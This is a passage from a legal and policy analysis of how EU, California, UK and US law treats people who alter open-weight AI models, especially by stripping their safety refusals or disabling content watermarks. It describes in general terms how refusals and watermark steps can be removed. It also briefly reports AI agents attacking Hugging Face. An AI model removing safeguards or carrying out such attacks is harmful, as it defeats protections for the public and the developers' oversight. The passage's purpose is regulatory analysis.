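The modifier would reply that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, which the change did not alter, and that the European Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies models. The modifier could also quote the Commission, which tells the public that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when they exceed the one-third threshold. The modifier probably has the better argument, at least against a fine for conduct that predates any change in the guidelines. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

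To be a provider, a modifier must also supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a model away can be commercial, for example if it attracts customers to a paid service, but a hobbyist with nothing to sell may not be a provider under the Act.

The European Commission considers that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. Advising doctors on poisoned patients could well qualify, even though the hospital keeps its model to itself. The hospital avoids a provider's duties mainly because its fine-tuning is so small.

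### What the original developer must do about later changes

If the modifier has no duties, any responsibility for the altered model under these rules lies with the original developer. That responsibility is limited for most models, because the Act requires risk assessment only for models with systemic risk. The developer of a smaller open-source model can publish it even if anyone can remove its safeguards in minutes, as long as the developer has a copyright policy and a training summary.

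Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce their risks throughout the model's life, including risks from how people use it. The European Commission excuses them from foreseeing the effects of modifications above the one-third threshold, which suggests it expects them to consider smaller modifications. Safeguard removal is easy to foresee, since people have already published thousands of altered models.

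The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to implement safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. It also lists vulnerability to guardrail removal as a source of systemic risk for signatories to consider. Meta declined to sign the Code. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by other adequate means.

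Open-weight developers will struggle to meet this standard through safety training alone, because modifiers can undo that training. A developer could instead test a version without safeguards and publish the weights only if that version's risks are acceptable. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that a modifier could exploit, though a determined modifier might train the model on some of it later.

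The Code also expects providers to monitor their models after release. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, met with signatories in July 2026 and discussed using usage data when assessing a model's risks. An open-weight developer gets no such data from the hospital's server and has to rely on public evidence, such as incident reports and the altered models people upload.

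For the most advanced models, the Act therefore affects the decision to release weights more than what people do with them afterwards. A developer that takes the Code seriously might decide not to release a model's weights, and the hospital would then be unable to modify it.

### Changing a high-risk system or its purpose

The Act has separate rules for AI systems. A system is a finished application, such as a chatbot or a diagnostic tool, and usually contains a model. Systems are "high-risk" if people use them for certain sensitive purposes, including hiring, policing and sorting emergency patients, or if they are safety components of regulated products such as some medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and have the system assessed before it goes on the market.

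Under Article 25, which the European Commission's *Article 25* summarises, someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- They put their own name or trademark on it.
- They make a substantial modification to it, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification to a high-risk system is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment of the system, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or changes its intended purpose. The amount of computation used does not matter. Suppose a hospital buys a triage system whose model refuses to rank patients when important test results are missing. If the supplier relied on those refusals to show that the system was safe, removing them would probably make the hospital the provider, even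 though the change took seconds.

The hospital could also become a provider without changing the weights. If it bought a general-purpose assistant and began using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the new purpose would make the system high-risk and the hospital its provider. If it downloaded a bare model and built the triage tool itself, it would be the provider because it developed the system. Removing refusals from an assistant that only answers toxicologists' questions does not in itself change the assistant's purpose, but the hospital would still have to check whether the assistant counted as a medical device, particularly if it recommended treatment for individual patients.

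Once someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role for that system, though it must normally cooperate and supply the necessary information. The original provider can avoid having to hand over documentation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers' restrictions on changes rarely have a definite effect under public law. This one does, but it affects only what the developer owes the modifier and does not make the change illegal.

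These duties are not yet in force. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for safety components of products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes guidelines that the AI Office is writing on substantial modification and on how responsibility passes between companies. The guidelines may clarify when removing a safeguard counts as a substantial modification.

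### Liability when an altered model injures someone

The one-third threshold does not affect who pays for an injury. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. For products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the main rules are in the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which each member state must write into its national law. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer by proving a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

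A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law sometimes defines which modifications are substantial. Where it doesn't, the directive requires both of the following:

- The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
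- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the level of risk.

Removing all of a model's refusals changes its performance and will often increase the risk. It is less clear that the manufacturer failed to foresee the change, because the Code of Practice encourages developers of the most advanced models to consider it. A modifier could argue that a change is not substantial if it appears in the developer's risk assessment. If so, a developer's careful assessment would protect the modifier from liability. A court might avoid that result by deciding that a manufacturer "foresees" a change only if it designs the product to allow for the change, and that a warning is not enough.

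Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model, and a patient is harmed because the model gave a doctor the wrong dose for an antidote. The patient could claim against the hospital as manufacturer if using the model on its own wards counts as putting it into service in the course of a commercial activity. A public hospital that treats patients for free has a stronger argument that it does not. The hospital would escape liability if it proved that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence is harder to use for a model than for a machine with separate parts, because ordinary fine-tuning can change all the weights. It would be easier if the hospital had kept its changes in a separate adapter and could show that the model gave the same wrong dose without it.

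The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads an altered model under an MIT licence and earns nothing from it is therefore probably safe from these claims. This is less certain for an altered Llama model, because Llama's licence restricts how the model can be used and may not count as free and open-source. If a company builds the volunteer's model into a product and sells it, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. Commercial suppliers can't rely on the disclaimers in open-source licences, because the directive does not let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

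The directive might not cover people who publish only weights. According to its preamble, it applies to software but not to information, such as the content of a digital file or a program's source code. A finished chatbot is plainly software, but a file of weights that does nothing until someone loads it into another program is harder to classify. It is hard to say whether weights are a computer program under copyright law for much the same reasons.

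The directive also lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. A company that loses money when criminals attack it with an altered model can't claim under the directive, although it may have other claims under national law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including Llama 4 and many others that people modify today, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

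The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

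On September 11, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that formal proceedings against the two companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

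None of this publicly known activity concerns someone who modified another developer's model. The Commission's strongest power, ordering a provider to withdraw a model, would also be of limited use against such a person, because it could not recover copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Most of those people would not be providers, so the Commission could not use its powers over general-purpose models to make them restore the safeguards or stop using the altered version.

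## California's rules on altered models

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against harm from copies altered by other people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The state now has a law on the largest models that applies to almost no one who modifies a model, and a law on labelling AI-generated content that requires developers to act against some people who do.

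### Responsibility for derivatives under SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have applied to "covered models", defined as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell below that threshold. A person who fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model, and taken on a developer's duties, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

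For the smallest covered models, California's fixed threshold was almost the same as the EU's later one-third test, since a third of 10²⁶ is 3.3 × 10²⁵. But the EU's threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. Someone modifying a model trained with 10²⁷ operations becomes a provider in the EU above 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and would have become a developer in California at about a tenth of that.

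Any smaller change produced a "covered model derivative". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the term also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed after training by some method other than fine-tuning. *SB 1047*, an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Subtracting the refusal pattern adjusts the weights by arithmetic instead, so it would probably have produced a derivative, however much computation it took.

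The duties concerning derivatives fell on the original developer. According to the law firm Foley (2024), the bill prohibited making a covered model or a derivative available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose such a risk.

A hospital that removed a covered model's refusals would therefore have had no obligations under the bill. Before release, the developer would have had to consider what the model could do without its refusals and what it could do after someone else spent up to $10 million training it on dangerous material.

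### The dispute over the bill

Open-source developers objected that they would be held responsible for changes they could not see or prevent. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image generators, warned that California was about to bring open innovation "to a grinding halt". He thought changing a few provisions would solve the problem.

Supporters replied that hardly anyone would have new duties. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page supporting the bill, argued that many leading developers already did similar testing, and that a developer could still open-source a covered model after testing it and reasonably judging the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that the bill imposed no requirements on people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model. He called it the best light-touch bill anyone was likely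 to get.

The supporters were right about modifiers and small developers, but the objection is stronger for a large company that wants to release weights. The company's tests would have had to show that the model was acceptable without its safety training, which seems fair. Requiring the company to anticipate $10 million of someone else's training is harder to defend, because it can test a model with the refusals removed but not with every dataset that somebody might add. However, the bill required only reasonable care, so a developer that missed an unlikely modification would have had a defence.

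Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message of September 29, 2024. He thought that a test based on size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. The first criticism applies well to altered models. In 2024 people were already publishing models modified to stop refusing requests, and almost certainly none of these derived from a model large enough for the bill to cover.

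### SB 53 and the developer's own modifications

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law mostly requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor Newsom's office, 2025) presents it as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

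The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its frontier-model threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages. The company must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its frontier model.

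Under this way of counting, an altered frontier model starts out above the threshold, but a person who fine-tunes another company's model is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves. The hospital's 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations are less than one 20-millionth of the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

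SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's category of model derivatives. It requires large developers to describe how they protect model weights from unauthorised modification, but this applies only to unreleased weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a draft of SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

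Developers may still have to report harm from an altered model. They must tell the state about unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. Legislators probably had hackers in mind, but removing safeguards in breach of a licence is arguably unauthorised modification too. An Apache licence authorises the same change, so a developer that forbids safeguard removal may have more to report than one that allows it.

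New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies mainly to companies that train the largest models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a frontier model's answers, but the rule applied only if the computation cost more than $5 million. Amendments have since brought the Act closer to SB 53. Neither version comes close to covering someone who removes a model's refusals on a rented computer.

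### A licence rule for labelling AI-generated content

The AI Transparency Act does affect small modifiers, through the developer's licence. Its main purpose is to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio. Providers must embed a "latent disclosure" in this material, a software-readable mark that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. The rule doesn't cover text, so it doesn't affect the hospital's toxicology assistant, but it would affect an image model that the hospital used to make practice X-rays for its trainees.

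As first enacted, the *California AI Transparency Act* required providers to contractually require licensees to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If a provider knew that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer add the mark, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The National Law Review explains that a provider that broke the Act faced a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

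These duties were due to start in January 2026. *AB 853* (2025) postponed them to August 2, and by then legislators were already rewriting the licence rule. The new version, SB 1000, took effect when Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, so the original rule was in force for less than two months.

| Version | What a provider must do on learning that a licensee has disabled the mark | Time allowed |
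|---|---|---|
| Act of 2024 | Revoke the licence | 96 hours |
| SB 1000, March 2026 draft | Revoke the licence | 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June 2026 draft | Terminate the authorisation of an "identifiable" licensee | 72 hours |
| SB 1000 as enacted | Terminate the authorisation of an identifiable licensee, or notify the licensee that it is not complying | 72 hours |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) listed no registered opponents to the June draft. Later that month, GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. Open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing permission. The coalition also argued that revoking licences was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to people who modify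 and deploy AI systems. It preferred the approach of a European code of practice, which lets developers meet their duty by telling users about good practice in the documentation.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software. He pointed out that the MIT licence lets people who redistribute software add terms, so a developer could add the one California wanted. Licences in the GPL family already end when someone breaks their conditions, and they require anyone who cannot obey both the licence and an outside legal duty to stop distributing the software. Kühn added that the coalition had not named any system the law would stop anyone from releasing, and that the AI systems in wide use were not free software.

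The coalition had the better argument about models already released. Black Forest Labs has published image-model weights under Apache 2.0, whose grant is expressly irrevocable, so the company can't add a new term to copies that people already hold. Kühn's point about the GPL shows that the licence and the statute can coexist, but only because distribution would stop, which is what the coalition feared.

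The enacted version gave the coalition much of what it wanted. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), when licensing a system, providers must now notify licensees of their obligations. Providers have no duty to monitor their licensees, but a provider that learns of a violation can send a notice instead of terminating the licence. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore compliance or to stop using the system and any copy or modified version of it, and stop making them available. It must report which it has done. If the licensee sends no report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must inform the California Attorney General.

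California made a similar concession in a law that requires operating systems to pass on users' age ranges. As Slater (2026) describes in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. He argues that a developer's duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls. SB 1000 follows that principle less fully, because it keeps a duty to act but limits it to violations the provider knows about.

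### Anonymous downloads and permissive licences

The notice procedure works even when a model's licence is irrevocable. If the hospital's image model was released under Apache 2.0, its developer could send a notice without withdrawing any permission. The hospital's duty to fix or stop using the model would come from the statute, so it should depend less than a licence term does on whether copyright covers the weights or whether the hospital ever accepted a contract.

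It may still matter whether the hospital is a "licensee". Henderson and Lemley criticised the original Act for relying on licences when there may be no rights to license. A person who obtained uncopyrighted weights from someone else's upload, without agreeing to any terms, could argue that they hold no licence and need none. A court might instead read "licensee" as covering anyone to whom the developer offers permission, since the Act would otherwise not cover many of the people it is meant to restrain.

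Anonymous downloads are a more serious weakness. Hugging Face lets people download many models without an account, so the developer often doesn't know who its users are. If the hospital's engineers disable the mark and tell no one, the developer has no duty to look for the change, and an unmarked X-ray carries no trace of the model that made it. If the engineers described the change in a published paper, the developer would know that an identifiable licensee had made it, and the 72 hours would begin. A modifier who publishes under a pseudonym falls between these cases, because the developer can message a username without knowing whose it is.

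Disabling the mark can also be trivial. The script released with the first public version of Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step, which users could delete without changing the weights. The Act requires a mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible. This requirement seems to concern the mark in a finished picture rather than the marking function, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent users from disabling.

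SB 1000 also made it easier to act against modifiers directly. The original Act covered only providers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) confirms that the amended Act covers any generative system publicly accessible in California. If the hospital uploaded its altered image model, it would probably become a provider. It would then have to mark the images and offer a free tool for checking them, or direct users to somebody else's. The licence rule therefore adds most when a modifier keeps the altered model private, which is also when the rule is hardest to apply.

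From January 1, 2027, AB 853 also forbids sites that host models for download from knowingly offering a system that does not place the required marks. Removing the million-user threshold widened this ban to cover models from small uploaders. The state can enforce the ban far more easily against a host than against an anonymous user, because a host can be identified and contacted.

### Whether the same rule could protect safety training

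A legislature could try to copy this mechanism to protect a model's refusals instead of the mark, but it would first have to require those refusals. The labelling rule works because the Transparency Act specifies what a mark must contain, and a licensee breaks the rule by making a system that no longer meets that specification. Neither the Transparency Act nor SB 53 lists requests that a model must refuse. Without such a list, a licence rule would protect any refusals the developer had chosen to train, such as refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square.

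Compliance with a rule on refusals would also be harder to judge. Software can check whether an image carries a readable mark, but a model may refuse some wordings of a request and answer others. The statute would need a standard test and a passing score, and developers could then train altered models to pass the test.

A right to correct the problem would suit safety training better than automatic revocation. The hospital could respond to a notice by installing a filter that blocks requests about weapons but lets toxicologists ask about lethal doses. Under SB 1000, a licensee can likewise restore compliance and keep using the system. A legislature would have to decide whether a filter the hospital can switch off at any time is an adequate replacement.

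Developers would know about far more violations, because people who remove a watermark rarely advertise it, whereas Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models labelled "abliterated". A developer that read the list of these models would have 72 hours to deal with each uploader it could identify, but one that never looked would have no duty to act. The licence rule would not cover people who only downloaded an altered model, because someone else modified it.

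A ban on knowingly hosting such models, patterned on AB 853, would cover more of them, if the Constitution allowed it. Hosts would find it hard to deny knowing what a model was if its uploader had labeled it. Uploaders would probably then stop labeling their models, and hosts would have to test each one to find out what it refuses.

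## Criminal bans on adapting models to make abuse images

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to adapt a model for creating images of child sexual abuse. The offence is narrower than a general ban on removing safeguards. It depends on the purpose of the change, not on the developer's licence or the amount of computation used.

It was already illegal in the UK to make, possess or share abuse images, including AI-generated ones. But according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the models that offenders had altered to produce them were legal, even though some offenders were selling these models at a large profit.

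### The acts covered and the state of mind required

Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. The new section covers anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for use in creating abuse images or in "facilitating" their creation. It also covers anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are plainly information in electronic form, so a court would not have to decide whether they are also a computer program, as it might in a copyright case. The definition is also wide enough to cover an adapter, a file of weight differences or a tool that alters models, if somebody made it for the forbidden use.

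Keeping the altered model private is no defence. A person commits the offence of adapting once they have changed the model for the purpose of making abuse images, even if the model never produces one.

Section 46A does not state what a person who makes or adapts a generator must have known or intended. The words "for use" probably require the person to have that use in mind, because it is hard to adapt something for a use otherwise. English courts also presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly provided otherwise. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords applied that presumption to quash the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in her farmhouse without her knowledge.

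The rule for possession and supply is stricter. The accused has to prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was a generator. A person who received one without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

Further defences protect people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, as well as the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom. A host such as Hugging Face does not commit the offence by storing a generator that a user uploaded, if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out.

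The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders register. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, and a company's directors are personally liable if they consented to the crime or connived at it.

The offence may not be in force yet. It takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the official text marked it as not in force on August 25, 2026. The Act's new pornography offences took effect on November 6, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), but it is unclear whether section 72 has also taken effect. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions, which their authorities bring into force. The Scottish version covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the other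 versions also cover some drawings and cartoons.

### A general model and one altered for the purpose

Offenders could probably use many general image models to produce illegal images, so a ban on every model with that capability would have covered a great deal of lawful software. The government's factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically for this material. Because the Act contains no exemption for developers, that assurance depends entirely on the purpose test.

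Parliament could have gone further, as it did in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers people who supply a program or data believing it is likely to be used for hacking, even if they don't intend that use. Section 46A has no equivalent provision. On the natural reading, a developer who releases a general image model knowing that a few users will abuse it has not made the model for that abuse.

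For the same reason, most people who remove all of a model's refusals do not commit the offence. Suppose the hospital does this to an image model that won't draw wounds for its trauma trainees. The altered model might produce illegal images that the original would have refused, but the hospital adapted it for medical teaching. A hobbyist who removes every refusal because he dislikes restrictions has no sexual purpose either. The toxicology assistant is even more clearly outside the offence, because it produces only text and nobody altered it to help make images.

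A prosecutor could still challenge a modifier's account of their purpose, using evidence such as the fine-tuning data, the model's name and description, and the modifier's messages. Someone who removed a model's refusals and then posted it in a forum where people had asked for help making abuse images would struggle to claim a neutral purpose. Section 46A also does not require the illegal use to be the only or main purpose.

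Whether someone possesses a generator depends on the purpose of whoever made or adapted the model, which can produce odd results. Suppose B adapts a model to make abuse images and uploads it under a harmless name, and C downloads it to make landscape pictures. C possesses a generator and has to rely on the defence of having had no cause to suspect that it was one. D, who downloads an ordinary model planning to make abuse images with it, does not possess a generator, but commits a different crime by making or attempting to make such an image.

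### The stricter test for fake intimate images

A second offence concerns tools that make fake intimate pictures of people, often called nudification tools. Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026) record that the government proposed it only in February 2026, when the bill was well advanced. It has been in force since June 29, under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives the police guidance on it. It differs from the first offence in several ways:

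| | Child abuse images (section 72) | Fake intimate images (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply |
| Test of purpose | Made or adapted "for use" in creating the images | Whether a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use |
| Defence for taking precautions | None | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent use without the subject's consent |
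| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| In force | Not by August 25, 2026 | Since June 29, 2026 |

Section 99 does not cover possession, although Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* lists it among the acts covered by the new offences without distinguishing between them. Someone who only downloads a nudification tool therefore doesn't commit the section 99 offence, but using the tool to make a picture of an adult without consent is a separate crime.

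Section 99 is the riskier of the two for someone who removes refusals without a sexual purpose, because a court would consider how the circumstances look to a reasonable person. A reasonable person might still see a published model with no refusals as a general image model. But if the model's page displays sample nudes of celebrities, the modifier's private motives would hardly matter.

If a court found that the model was for making intimate images, the modifier would have to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. That would be very difficult for someone who had deleted the model's safeguards without replacing them. A modifier who removed the refusals about wounds but kept those about nudity would have a stronger case. It is less clear what steps would be enough for someone who publishes weights, since the next user can remove the nudity refusals too.

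### Permission to test models

Testing whether a model can produce illegal images may involve producing some. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, the government accepted that testers could be prosecuted for this (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse material. In a letter to an opposition peer, the Home Office minister Hanson said the government would extend this power to cover extreme pornography, intimate image abuse and advice on grooming (*L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*).

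Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including the one in section 46A. Testers may check whether somebody has adapted a technology to make prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it for that. The second kind of test seems broad enough to cover a laboratory that removes a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them. The regulations may set conditions, make it a crime to break them, and charge fees.

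However, sections 111 and 112 protect nobody until the Secretary of State makes the regulations and authorises the tester. An independent researcher who acts without authorisation would have to rely on, and prove, the defence for preventing or investigating crime. The list also omits the section 99 offence, though the Secretary of State can add offences to it. This omission matters more for testers who have to alter a model first than for those who test existing tools, because section 99 does not punish possession.

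### The European Union's ban

The EU's December 2026 ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images is part of the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and is aimed mainly at businesses. A violation can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but the Act itself does not impose prison sentences.

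On the terms that EU negotiators announced, the ban applies to three kinds of conduct:

- placing a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material
- placing a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent people from making it
- using a system to make it

Under the second item, a company that removed every refusal from an image generator and offered the result to the public could break the ban even if it had no interest in sexual images. An open-source licence would not exempt the company, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

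The ban probably does not cover someone who modifies a model privately, because altering a model at home does not place anything on the market, and the Act's duties on users do not apply to purely personal, non-professional activity. A volunteer who uploads an altered model without any commercial activity may also fall outside the ban. The volunteer could also argue that the ban applies to systems, and that bare weights are a model. National criminal law fills part of this gap because EU countries must already punish the production of realistic child abuse images, but that duty does not extend to the model that made them. The British offence, by contrast, applies to people who modify models at home and to the weights themselves.

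### San Francisco's suit against nudification sites

American authorities have acted against the use of altered models to make abuse images without any law against altering the models. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. His office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The complaint alleged that the sites relied on altered versions of open image models.

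Chiu sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets government lawyers sue businesses over practices that break other laws, in this case those against deepfake pornography, intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. In June 2025 one operator, Briver LLC, settled for $100,000 and accepted a permanent court order against running such sites. By then ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, according to the city attorney's office.

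The settlement set no precedent, and no judge had to decide whether altering the models was lawful. The city could base its case on what the sites offered the public, without finding out who had changed the weights or what the models' licences allowed. It did not sue the developers of the original models. The city could act only after the sites were in business and had harmed people, whereas the British offences allow the police to act before anybody makes an image.

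### What a purpose test can do about safeguard removal

A ban based on purpose does not depend on copyright or a contract, so it avoids most of the problems that developers face when they try to control their models. It also does not restrict the hospital.

Section 46A does little about a person who removes all of a model's refusals and publishes the result. That person may make crimes much easier without any criminal purpose, and offenders can then use the model without adapting it further. The offenders are still guilty of making the images, but the section does not stop the supply of general models that will make them. Anonymous modifiers and those in other countries are also hard to prosecute.

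A model's purpose is also a better legal test for abuse images than it would be for most other harms. Child abuse images are illegal for almost anyone to possess, so a model trained specifically to produce them is strong evidence of its maker's intent. Parliament could also make it a crime to adapt a model for use in poisoning people, but it would rarely be clear from the file whether a poisoner or a toxicologist had altered it.

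The Computer Misuse Act deals with a similar problem. Security staff and criminals both use hacking tools, and the Act punishes suppliers who believe that criminal use is likely. That rule might already apply to someone who publishes an altered model that is good at finding ways into other people's computers, if they believe it is likely to be used for crime. Extending the rule to other crimes would cover more people who publish models without safeguards. It would also put people at risk of prosecution if they publish such models for researchers, knowing that criminals will download them too.

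## Whether the United States could ban safeguard removal by statute

Congress could copy Britain's purpose-based offence, or go further and ban safeguard removal outright. American courts could strike down either law if it violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, an obstacle Parliament did not face. The best guide is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that decrypted DVDs.

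### The program that unlocked DVDs

Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. In 1999 he posted DeCSS on the magazine's website. A Norwegian teenager and others had written the program to decrypt films on DVD. Film studios sued under section 1201's ban on supplying tools for breaking digital locks. The trial judge ordered Corley to take the program down and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that offered it, and the appeals court in New York upheld the order.

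The appeals court held that code is speech because programmers can read it and learn from it. The judges thought a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But code also makes a computer do something, and the court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. The judges treated a law aimed only at what a program does as content-neutral, meaning the law applies regardless of the ideas the program conveys.

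A content-neutral law has to pass a test called intermediate scrutiny:

- It serves a substantial government interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

A law that singles out speech for its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because it requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Section 1201 faced an easier test and passed, because preventing piracy was a substantial interest and Corley had suggested no milder way to deal with a program that anyone in the world could instantly download and pass on.

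Courts have considered similar questions in three other disputes:

| Case | What the person wanted to publish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) | The source code of an encryption program | The appeals court struck down a rule requiring a government licence, but later withdrew its opinion |
| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Encryption programs for a law course | The appeals court held that source code is protected speech, called for intermediate scrutiny and returned the case to the trial court |
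| *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022 and 2024) | A book on computer security, and a device and code for saving and editing locked video | The appeals court in Washington twice rejected challenges to section 1201 |

*Bernstein* has the most helpful reasoning for people who publish altered models, but it is no longer a precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing. In *Green*, the judges again focused on what the code did, so the approach in *Corley* is still current. The government also accepted in that case that section 1201 would not stop the security researcher Matthew Green from publishing his book.

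### Whether weights are speech

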